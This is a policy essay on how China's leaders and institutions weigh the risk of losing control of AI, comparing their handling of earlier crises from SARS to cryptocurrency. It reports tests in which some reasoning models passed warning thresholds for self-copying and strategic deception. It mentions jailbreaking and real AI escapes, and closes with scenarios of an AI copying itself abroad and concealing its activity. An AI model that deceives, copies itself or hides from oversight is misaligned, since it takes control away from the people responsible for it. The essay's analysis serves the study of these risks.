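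In February 2025 several of these people came together in the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its members include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to be structured to test frontier models. Its main job is diplomatic, so its existence is stronger evidence that Beijing wants a voice on AI safety abroad than that leaders act on its members' advice.

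Scientists' most direct route to the Party's leaders is a lecture to the Politburo. Gao Wen lectured its members on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. Official summaries record that the lecturers explained the subject and made suggestions, but not what they said, so they don't show whether Gao told Xi about the danger of AI that rewrites its own goals or spoke only about chips and talent.

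State laboratories are another link, though their directors face conflicting demands. Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen created them to speed up research and train people, according to RAND. A director who reported that his field was moving too fast would be arguing against his laboratory's purpose. Yet the heads of two of these laboratories, Zhou Bowen in Shanghai and Huang in Beijing, have called for more safety work.

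At least some of the scientists' language has reached China's leaders. In Dalian, Li Qiang warned of the "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", as translated in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Early in 2026 Xi told a meeting of Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). This was months before his speech in Shanghai, so he did not raise the subject only with foreign guests. Version 3.0 of the safety framework, The Straits Times notes, also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. The framework says regulators should monitor whether AI might exceed what humans can anticipate and control, which was also Amodei's worry.

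It is harder to tell whether leaders have also absorbed the scientists' sense of urgency. They hear from experts who disagree, so a leader who wants growth can listen to Gao without silencing Yao. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen Yixin's essay does not mention human extinction, which Xue had described as a danger in print three years earlier. Either the warning did not reach Chen's ministry or his staff thought it less important than deepfakes.

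### What people can say

Chinese experts usually avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. But according to Logogram, they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. Loss of control seems to be one of those subjects. Officials use the phrase, so a scientist who warns about it can quote Xi in support.

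People have less freedom to criticise AI products that are already on sale. The New York Times reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes after they attracted wide attention online. State media compared taxi drivers who feared for their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Independent trade unions, which have been among the strongest critics of AI in the West, are illegal in China.

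It therefore appears safer to say that AI might one day escape human control than to say that a particular Chinese company's car has crashed. In their warnings, Yao, Huang and the others discuss AI in general and do not accuse any Chinese laboratory of negligence. An engineer with evidence that an AI had actually escaped control would be in a position more like that of someone who posts about a crash. The dictator's dilemma may thus affect reports of particular failures much more than general advice. Leaders could understand the theory of loss of control quite well and still not hear about the first case in China.

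Some people also stay silent because the subject doesn't interest their colleagues. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, told Kuo that people in the industry often ignore such discussions, think AI is at a very early stage, and care mainly about capabilities and innovation.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is one of two organisations at the centre of Chinese work on dangerous AI abilities. Logogram credits it with much of the best Chinese research on evaluating AI for such abilities. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed the "45-degree law", which holds that AI safety and capability should improve at the same rate, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for comparing gains in safety and capability.

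The laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. As Yang Qingfeng and colleagues summarise it, the framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and risks to society as a whole. A developer first identifies the risks and sets a yellow line and a red line for each. The yellow line gives an early warning, and a model beyond the red line is too dangerous to develop or release further. The developer then analyses and evaluates the model, reduces the risks it finds, and puts someone in charge of the process.

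In July 2025 the researchers used the framework to test more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, including self-copying and strategic deception of people. The filing rules do not require such tests. The researchers found that no model had crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-copying and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had crossed it.

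Concordia also runs a public website that plots the capability of 47 frontier models against their safety. Its scores cover cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that Concordia publishes the results in Chinese and English without apparent difficulty. Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference, where Concordia held its own safety forum, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, can therefore rank Chinese companies below American ones on safety and still hold an event at the state's main AI conference.

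The ranking puts OpenAI and Anthropic first, Google and xAI behind them, and Chinese companies lower still. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research group, found the same order when he tested how easily users could "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their safety rules. The Cognitive Revolution argues that most of the gap between the United States and China disappears once OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded.

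Jailbreaking tests measure how well a model is protected against people who want to misuse it. A model that gives a terrorist instructions for making a toxin is obeying its user, so failing such a test is weak evidence about whether the model would resist being switched off. The tests are even less informative about open-weight models, because users can remove their safety training. Concordia's scores are more relevant because they include loss of control, although a company could have a good overall score despite a weakness in that area.

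The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, had outside experts grade the policies and models of seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C−, xAI and Meta D, and the two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, F. No company received better than D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, so the American companies' lead came mainly from other areas. The institute added that its index rewards self-governance and openness, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need to govern themselves because the government already regulates them.

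### Required or chosen?

That caveat would excuse the Chinese companies if government rules covered the same dangers as the index. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes China's testing requirements for consumer products as stronger than any in the United States and roughly equal to what leading American companies do by choice. That describes the procedure fairly, but China's compulsory tests are mostly about content, while the American companies' voluntary tests also check for dangerous abilities.

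State demand therefore explains most of what Chinese companies do about forbidden speech, but much less of the testing for self-copying and deception, which no binding rule requires. Shanghai AI Laboratory does this testing with public money, so someone in government at least tolerates it. The laboratory's director has made safety a priority, while Huang's academy, which also has state backing, has done little safety work. This difference suggests that a director's convictions matter a great deal.

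Knight's impression was that Chinese developers see safety as part of making a product work, since customers don't want an agent that misbehaves. That gives companies a reason to fix faults customers would notice, but little reason to look for an ability that might appear only in a much stronger model. Export controls also leave them with less computing power than their American rivals. RAND finds that the shortage already forces them to choose between near-term progress on models and protection against future sanctions. Safety tests would compete with both for computing power.

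A person at a leading Chinese AI company told WIRED that security concerns were one reason the most advanced Chinese models were no longer open source, according to Bai. This would be caution that no rule requires. But the source was anonymous, and a company can also charge more for a model that nobody can download. Moonshot AI's open release of Kimi K3 in 2026 shows that the change is at most partial.

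The Party's priority on control has produced thorough testing of what chatbots say, while most of the work on AI that might escape human control has come from individual scientists, outside organisations and customers. Officials have allowed and sometimes funded that work, but they have not required companies to do it.

### What public optimism shows

People in China are among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of people in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans, according to The New York Times. Observers sometimes cite such figures as evidence that China isn't worried about AI.

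The question asks people to compare benefits with risks, so someone who thought AI had a small chance of ending civilisation could still say yes if they expected enormous benefits. It doesn't mention loss of control, and most people answering would probably think of their jobs, their phones or fake videos, and of AI as they know it. Chinese consumers use free chatbots, driverless taxis and medical assistants that save them from queuing at the hospital. These are good reasons to be pleased with AI in 2025, but they don't show whether a future system would obey its makers.

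Censorship may also affect survey answers. If officials remove posts about crashes and mock people who fear for their jobs, citizens will hear less about what can go wrong. Some may hesitate to criticise a national project to a pollster, though a survey can't measure how many.

Even an accurate poll would be weak evidence of what Party leaders think. Citizens don't elect them, and they receive briefings on cyberattacks and foreign laboratories that the public never sees. Some of the public's optimism also depends on believing that those in charge are careful. Parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government not to permit anything harmful. They could have that trust even if leaders were careless and censored bad news.

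Public opinion can still influence what leaders do. American politicians who want to regulate AI can point to worried voters, whereas a Chinese official who wants to restrain a popular industry would have to persuade his superiors without that help. Logogram points out that the experts' warnings are some of the most prominent views on AI that interested Chinese citizens hear, so public opinion could change. In early 2026 the New York Times found signs of growing unease over deepfakes, copyright and jobs.

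## How the Party has handled other risky or unruly technologies

AI agents have been acting on their own at scale for only a year or two, but the Party has a much longer record of handling epidemics, nuclear reactors, high-speed trains and industries that outgrew their regulators. In each case, we can ask how soon officials knew of a danger, when they told the public, and what finally made them act.

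### The Chernobyl comparison

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded after operators lost control of it during a safety test. The reactor's design made it unstable at low power. Engineers at another Soviet plant had found in 1983 that the emergency shutdown rods could briefly raise the power as they went in, but the Chernobyl operators did not know how dangerous this was. Moscow told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

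In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, begin with the Chernobyl accident. While the superpowers focused on their arms race, the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station, and authoritarian mismanagement made it worse. Drexel and Kelley think the rivalry over AI could similarly distract governments from the risk of accidents involving new pathogens, cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets, or trading software that crashes a market. They consider this danger "most severe in China".

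Their main reason is what they call disaster amnesia. When a train derails in the United States, it fills the news for weeks and legislators write new safety rules. In China the state suppresses the coverage and often falsifies the death toll, so the public can't demand change and the government doesn't have to learn from the disaster. They cite toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a train crash in 2011, after which officials found scapegoats and announced reforms that, in their view, did little for safety.

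They add that China is in a hurry, and that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the leader. They cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive for rapid industrialisation, which ended in a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. In 1996, a rocket from China's rushed satellite-launch industry also crashed into a Chinese town.

Drexel and Kelley also argue that Chinese officials make accidents worse by hiding them. In the 1990s local authorities suppressed reports that people were catching HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions. Drexel and Kelley put the number infected at one million or more, which is at the high end of published estimates, and say that many of the officials were later promoted. Kelley told Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, that Beijing takes more care to hide disasters than to avoid them.

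The argument is that accidents are more likely to start in China and to grow worse there once they have started. The cases support the second claim better. The famine was not a technological accident, but it shows what can happen when nobody dares to tell a leader that his plan is failing. Drexel and Kelley concede that the United States faces a high risk of damaging AI failures because it leads in developing the technology.

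Drexel repeated the argument a year later with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a guide to AI catastrophes for national security officials. They call the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated aspect of the subject. They attribute that likelihood to the Party's push to accelerate AI, its record in crises and its censorship of news about accidents. *Catalyzing Crisis* lists loss of control among the technical problems, alongside faults such as poor reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

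Their definition of a catastrophe makes this conclusion more likely. They classify crises by how well a state can respond, and define a catastrophe as a crisis whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". A government that handles emergencies badly will therefore have more catastrophes by definition, even if its laboratories have no more accidents than anyone else's. In 2025 Drexel again covered catastrophic risks, as one of four subjects in a study of Chinese-American competition (CNAS 2025).

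Chinese analysts use the Chernobyl comparison too. A researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, wrote in Global Times (2026) that the world urgently needed to avoid a "Chernobyl moment" in AI. The researcher proposed compulsory filing of major models, outside evaluation, and a shift from reviewing content to licensing dangerous abilities. These measures would fill several gaps in China's present rules. But the researcher treats misuse as the core problem, even though no one was misusing the reactor at Chernobyl, and complains that international debate dwells too much on whether models have a will of their own.

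### SARS, 2002–03

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) first appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes the official response in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). On 27 January 2003 experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on the new disease, marked "top secret". No official authorized to open it was available for three days. The law treated an infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor who warned the public risked prosecution.

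Residents of Guangzhou learned of the SARS outbreak by text message on 8 February. Provincial officials then admitted to 305 cases, but the propaganda bureau stopped further reporting on 23 February, shortly before the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Hospitals in other provinces knew almost nothing about the disease when their first patients arrived. Beijing's city government hid its cases from both the public and the central leadership. On 2 April the State Council, relying on a briefing from the health ministry, declared that SARS was under effective control.

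Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two television stations accusing the health minister of lying. When neither responded, Time magazine published his account on 9 April. On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, banned cover-ups. Three days later the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. The authorities then quarantined tens of thousands of people, and by the end of May they had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. The World Health Organization (WHO) lifted its warning against travel to Beijing on 24 June.

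SARS infected 8,098 people and killed 774, according to WHO figures cited in *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, a history of China's pandemic responses. Beijing's secrecy was only part of the cause, since doctors did not yet know how the disease spread, and Canada and Hong Kong struggled with it too. Hong Kong's government still faced heavy criticism for its response, though *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* describes it as more open than Beijing's.

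Scientific hierarchy also hampered China's response to SARS. In February 2003 the chief virologist of the national disease centre examined two samples and announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* reports that another Chinese group had evidence of a new coronavirus, but that its work got little attention. The mistake would have been easier to correct if researchers outside the centre had been able to obtain samples.

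Leaders acted five months after the first case, once people were dying in the capital and the foreign press had exposed the cover-up. These events threatened both public health and the Party's reputation, so it is hard to say which mattered more to them. The secrecy is easier to explain, since provincial officials worried about the local economy and everyone wanted calm during the Congress.

### The Wenzhou train crash, 2011

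On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning blew a fuse in signalling equipment near the city of Wenzhou. The equipment should have shown a red light when it failed, but it showed a stretch of track as empty while a high-speed train was standing on it. According to Railway Gazette, the dispatcher was handling at least ten trains during the storm, and he allowed another train to proceed. The stopped train reappeared on his screen less than a minute before the collision, which killed 40 people.

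Officials could not hide a crash on a viaduct, but they tried to control how the public understood it. Workers quickly buried parts of the wreckage. In leaked orders reproduced by China Digital Times, officials told the press not to investigate the causes and to run touching stories about blood donors. Millions of people asked questions on social media anyway, and many Chinese media outlets ignored the orders, according to China Media Project's *Bloody GDP* (2011).

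Central leaders responded quickly. The railway minister apologised the next day, ordered a two-month safety check and dismissed three officials. Within three weeks the State Council had lowered the speed of high-speed trains (Xin, *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, 2011). The government also stopped approving new high-speed lines while it investigated. The investigators missed their legal deadline of 20 November, which even state media criticised (Fox News, *China blames 54 officials for fatal bullet train crash*, 2011).

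The report finally came out on 28 December. It described serious design flaws, held 54 people responsible and published conversations between the drivers and the dispatcher. The State Council also rebuked the railway ministry for releasing information slowly, according to The Financial Express' *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (2011). The investigators did not say whether similar faults existed elsewhere on the network.

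Drexel and Kelley cite the Wenzhou train crash as a case where reform changed little, but the later record suggests otherwise. China went on to build the largest high-speed rail network in the world, and no other crash on it has killed nearly as many people. Censorship may have kept some facts about the accident from the public without stopping engineers from learning from it. Safety probably improved because the leadership wanted the trains to be safe and could not pretend that they were.

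### The first weeks of COVID-19

After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national disease centre. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021), a study of China's epidemic policies, describes COVID-19 as the test of these reforms. The reforms worked in the laboratory, where scientists identified the new virus in less than two weeks, compared with more than four months for the SARS virus, according to Huang in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*.

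The reporting system failed for political reasons. On 27 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan alerted her hospital to an unusual pneumonia, and national officials sent experts to the city four days later. Police then made the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, who had warned former classmates, sign a confession that he had spread false information. Censors deleted phrases such as "Wuhan Unknown Pneumonia" from social media. Local health officials defined a case so strictly that most patients did not qualify, and from 12 January hospitals could report a new case only after experts at two levels and the provincial health commission had approved it.

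Wuhan and its province, Hubei, held their annual political meetings between 6 and 17 January, and for most of that time the city announced no new cases. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that 1,723 people in the city had symptoms by 12 January. When Beijing's experts visited hospitals on 19 January, doctors answered them from a prepared script. The respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan kept asking until he learned that one patient had infected 14 health workers. He told the public on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and three days later the authorities sealed off Wuhan, after about five million people had left.

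Huang cites a study estimating that taking the same measures two weeks earlier would have cut China's cases by 86 per cent. He blames the delay mainly on local officials, since those who lost their posts in February were all from Hubei. However, Xi later said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January, and leaked accounts suggest he wanted measures that would not spoil the Lunar New Year holiday.

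The Party was slow to recognise the virus, but once central leaders accepted the danger, they became extremely cautious. They kept strict controls for almost three years, at great economic cost, and were slow to give up a policy with which Xi had identified himself. They then abandoned the controls suddenly in December 2022, soon after street protests. Outside researchers estimate that more than a million people died that winter.

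### Fukushima and the nuclear halt

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Five days after the tsunami, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of those already running or under construction. Approvals resumed in October 2012 under stricter standards. The government also ruled out inland plants until at least 2015, and kept postponing them afterwards.

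Leaders acted here on a physical danger, before anyone in China had been harmed. They also had to reassure a nervous public, as shoppers that week were stripping shops of iodised salt, mistakenly believing it would protect them from radiation. The disruption was modest, since approvals stopped for 19 months but work continued on more than 20 reactors.

Germany closed eight reactors for good after Fukushima, so China's caution after the accident was not a product of its political system. After the Hugging Face attack, another foreign accident, Beijing issued warnings and advice but halted nothing. That difference is easy to understand, since Fukushima drove more than 100,000 people from their homes and the attack hurt nobody. But it suggests that a foreign AI accident would have to be very visible before it changed what Chinese laboratories are allowed to do.

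### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos, but they carried no penalties, and investigators found that He had forged his ethics approval documents. Geneticists who examined his data concluded that the edits had not produced the change he intended.

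Drexel and Kelley note that He Jiankui at first received praise in China, and that the government turned against him after an international outcry. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Drexel and Kelley say that new legislation still leaves loopholes for similar experiments. He Jiankui returned to research after his release in 2022.

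The state punished He Jiankui after the gene-edited children were born, partly because he had embarrassed China abroad and broken its rules. Leaders had no reason to think that edited embryos threatened the Party. The law that followed should deter other scientists. Like the 2003 guidelines, China's advice on runaway AI describes the danger correctly but sets no penalty for ignoring it. The gene-editing case shows that Beijing can turn such advice into criminal law within about two years of a scandal.

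### Cryptocurrency and internet platforms

Bitcoin is the closest of these technologies to a system that nobody controls. Computers around the world run the same software, check one another's records and earn new coins for the work, which is called mining. No company issues the currency, so officials cannot summon a chief executive or order a recall.

The Party tightened its rules on cryptocurrency in stages. It barred banks from handling Bitcoin in 2013 and closed the exchanges in 2017. In May 2021 the State Council promised to crack down on mining, and that September the central bank and nine other bodies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. They cited fraud, money laundering and wasted electricity. Cryptocurrency also let people move savings abroad past the state's capital controls, while the central bank was testing its own digital currency.

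The ban came before any national crisis, although some investors had already lost money. By a widely used Cambridge University estimate, China had about two-thirds of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2020 and none by July 2021. Six months later the estimate for China was back up to about a fifth, because miners were working in secret. Others had moved their machines to the United States and Kazakhstan. The Party had pushed most mining out of China, but the worldwide network, which has no leader, soon recovered.

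Xi's government let internet platforms grow for years before it began a campaign against them in November 2020. Regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators in October. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, Ma's e-commerce company, 18.2 billion yuan, and began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi over its data two days after it listed in New York. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars.

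Regulators had some sound reasons to step in. Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. But the timing and breadth of the campaign suggest that leaders also feared companies with that much data, money and public influence. They accepted enormous losses to act before those companies had done anything to weaken the Party.

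### What made the Party act

| Case | Main reason for acting | Timing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | Physical danger, and exposure of the cover-up | After harm, five months from the first case | 774 deaths worldwide |
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Physical danger and public anger | After harm, within days | 40 deaths |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Physical danger, once experts had confirmed it | After harm, about seven weeks from the first known illness | A pandemic that earlier action might have limited |
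| Nuclear halt, 2011 | Physical danger | Before harm in China, after harm in Japan | 19 months without approvals |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Broken rules and embarrassment abroad | After harm, though the new law aims to prevent more | Three children with altered genes |
| Cryptocurrency ban, 2021 | Authority over money, plus fraud and energy use | Before a national crisis | An industry driven abroad or underground |
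| Platform crackdown, from 2020 | Authority over companies and data, plus financial risk | Largely before harm | Over a trillion dollars of market value |

In these cases the Party moved early when it saw a challenge to its authority, but usually waited for casualties when the danger was physical. The exception is the nuclear halt, which followed casualties and evacuations in Japan, not China. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Party's reasons overlap in most of them.

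If the pattern holds, Chinese leaders' response to uncontrollable AI will depend on what kind of danger they think it is. If they see it as an engineering hazard, like a faulty signal, they will probably promote the technology, issue advice and tighten the rules after an accident. If they see it as a rival for power, they might act before it does any harm, as they did with Ant. Musk says he tried to persuade them of this second view in 2023, but Chen Yixin's list of risks suggests that the security ministry does not hold it yet.

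### Boeing, aviation and the choice of cases

Companies in democracies also hide dangerous faults. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots tried to counteract it but failed, and all 189 people on board died.

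The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated internally that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. China's regulator grounded the country's MAX fleet the next day, before any other major regulator did, and the FAA followed two days after that. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

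China's quick decision to ground the plane was easier than it looks, because the plane was American and the two countries were in a trade dispute. It still protected Chinese passengers from a risk that the United States, the more open country, was accepting. American openness did more after the crashes, which killed 346 people. Congressional hearings, internal emails and lawsuits showed publicly how Boeing had misled its regulator, and Congress changed the law on approving aircraft.

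China also learned from accidents in aviation. Its airlines had a poor safety record in the 1990s, and two crashes in the spring of 2002 killed 241 people. Regulators then tightened pilot training and supervision, with American help. No Chinese airline had a fatal passenger crash from September 2010 until March 2022, even as traffic grew several times over. But after a China Eastern jet crashed in 2022, killing 132 people, officials returned to their earlier secrecy. Two years later, investigators had published only brief statements on the cause.

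So secrecy and good safety can coexist, at least for a technology with common international standards and foreign manufacturers who want to know why their planes crash. Aviation suggests that specialists can learn from accidents even if the public does not, which casts doubt on Kelley's prediction that China would not become more careful about technology because its media teach no lessons.

A critic can also object that Drexel and Kelley chose their cases because they ended badly, and that hazardous technologies rarely get coverage when nothing goes wrong. A fair test would list every hazardous technology that China has adopted, from dams to vaccines, and compare China's accidents with those of countries with similar incomes. The objection applies equally to the cases of restraint in the table, which are famous because Beijing did something dramatic. And the most serious AI escapes publicly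 known by late 2026 happened at American companies, though a Chinese one would be less likely to come to light.

These replies weaken the argument about where accidents start more than the argument about crisis management. Officials hid COVID-19 much as they had hidden SARS 17 years earlier, even though the government had spent heavily to prevent another cover-up.

### Where AI differs

Trains and aircraft became safer because engineers studied accidents and then tried again. A serious loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to do that, so a country's ability to learn from accidents may be less useful against that risk.

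Suppose, using invented figures, that one country has a 6 per cent chance of a serious accident each year until the first one happens, then reforms and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. Another country has a steady 3 per cent chance. Over 50 years, the country that reforms can expect about 1.3 accidents and the other about 1.5. But the country that reforms has a 95 per cent chance of at least one accident, against 78 per cent for the other. If the first accident can't be undone, the reforms come too late, and the country that reforms is the more dangerous of the two.

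Most AI failures will be smaller than that, and a government could learn from them as aviation engineers learn from near misses, but only if it hears about them. In the cases where officials kept the truth secret, people they did not control usually forced it out, including a retired surgeon, passengers with phones and doctors in Hong Kong. When an AI agent evades its tests inside a company, there are no such outsiders to report it.

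Even if Beijing built a good incident-reporting scheme for AI, the scheme might fail in the way the disease-reporting system did. Officials in Wuhan narrowed the definition of a "case", and a company could similarly narrow the definition of an "incident", for example by recording a configuration error when an AI agent tried to copy itself.

Software also gives officials much less time to respond. During the COVID-19 outbreak, 23 days passed between the arrival of the first national experts and the closure of Wuhan. A program can copy itself in minutes, without anyone traveling. The harsh measures that eventually worked against SARS depended on finding the sick and keeping them in one place.

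Outsiders would find AI harder to monitor than earlier technologies. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can determine what an algorithm can do, and that the same model may serve both scientific research and weapons. A Swedish monitoring station detected fallout from Chernobyl within two days, but no comparable instrument would alert Sweden, or Beijing, if a model in a Chinese data centre began concealing what it was doing.

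After banning Bitcoin mining in 2021, the Party could still raid the miners it found in China, but it could not shut down copies of the software running in Texas or Kazakhstan. If an escaped AI spread abroad in the same way, Beijing would need foreign governments' help to contain it, however strict its control at home. Containment could be harder than with Bitcoin because the AI might also try to avoid being found.
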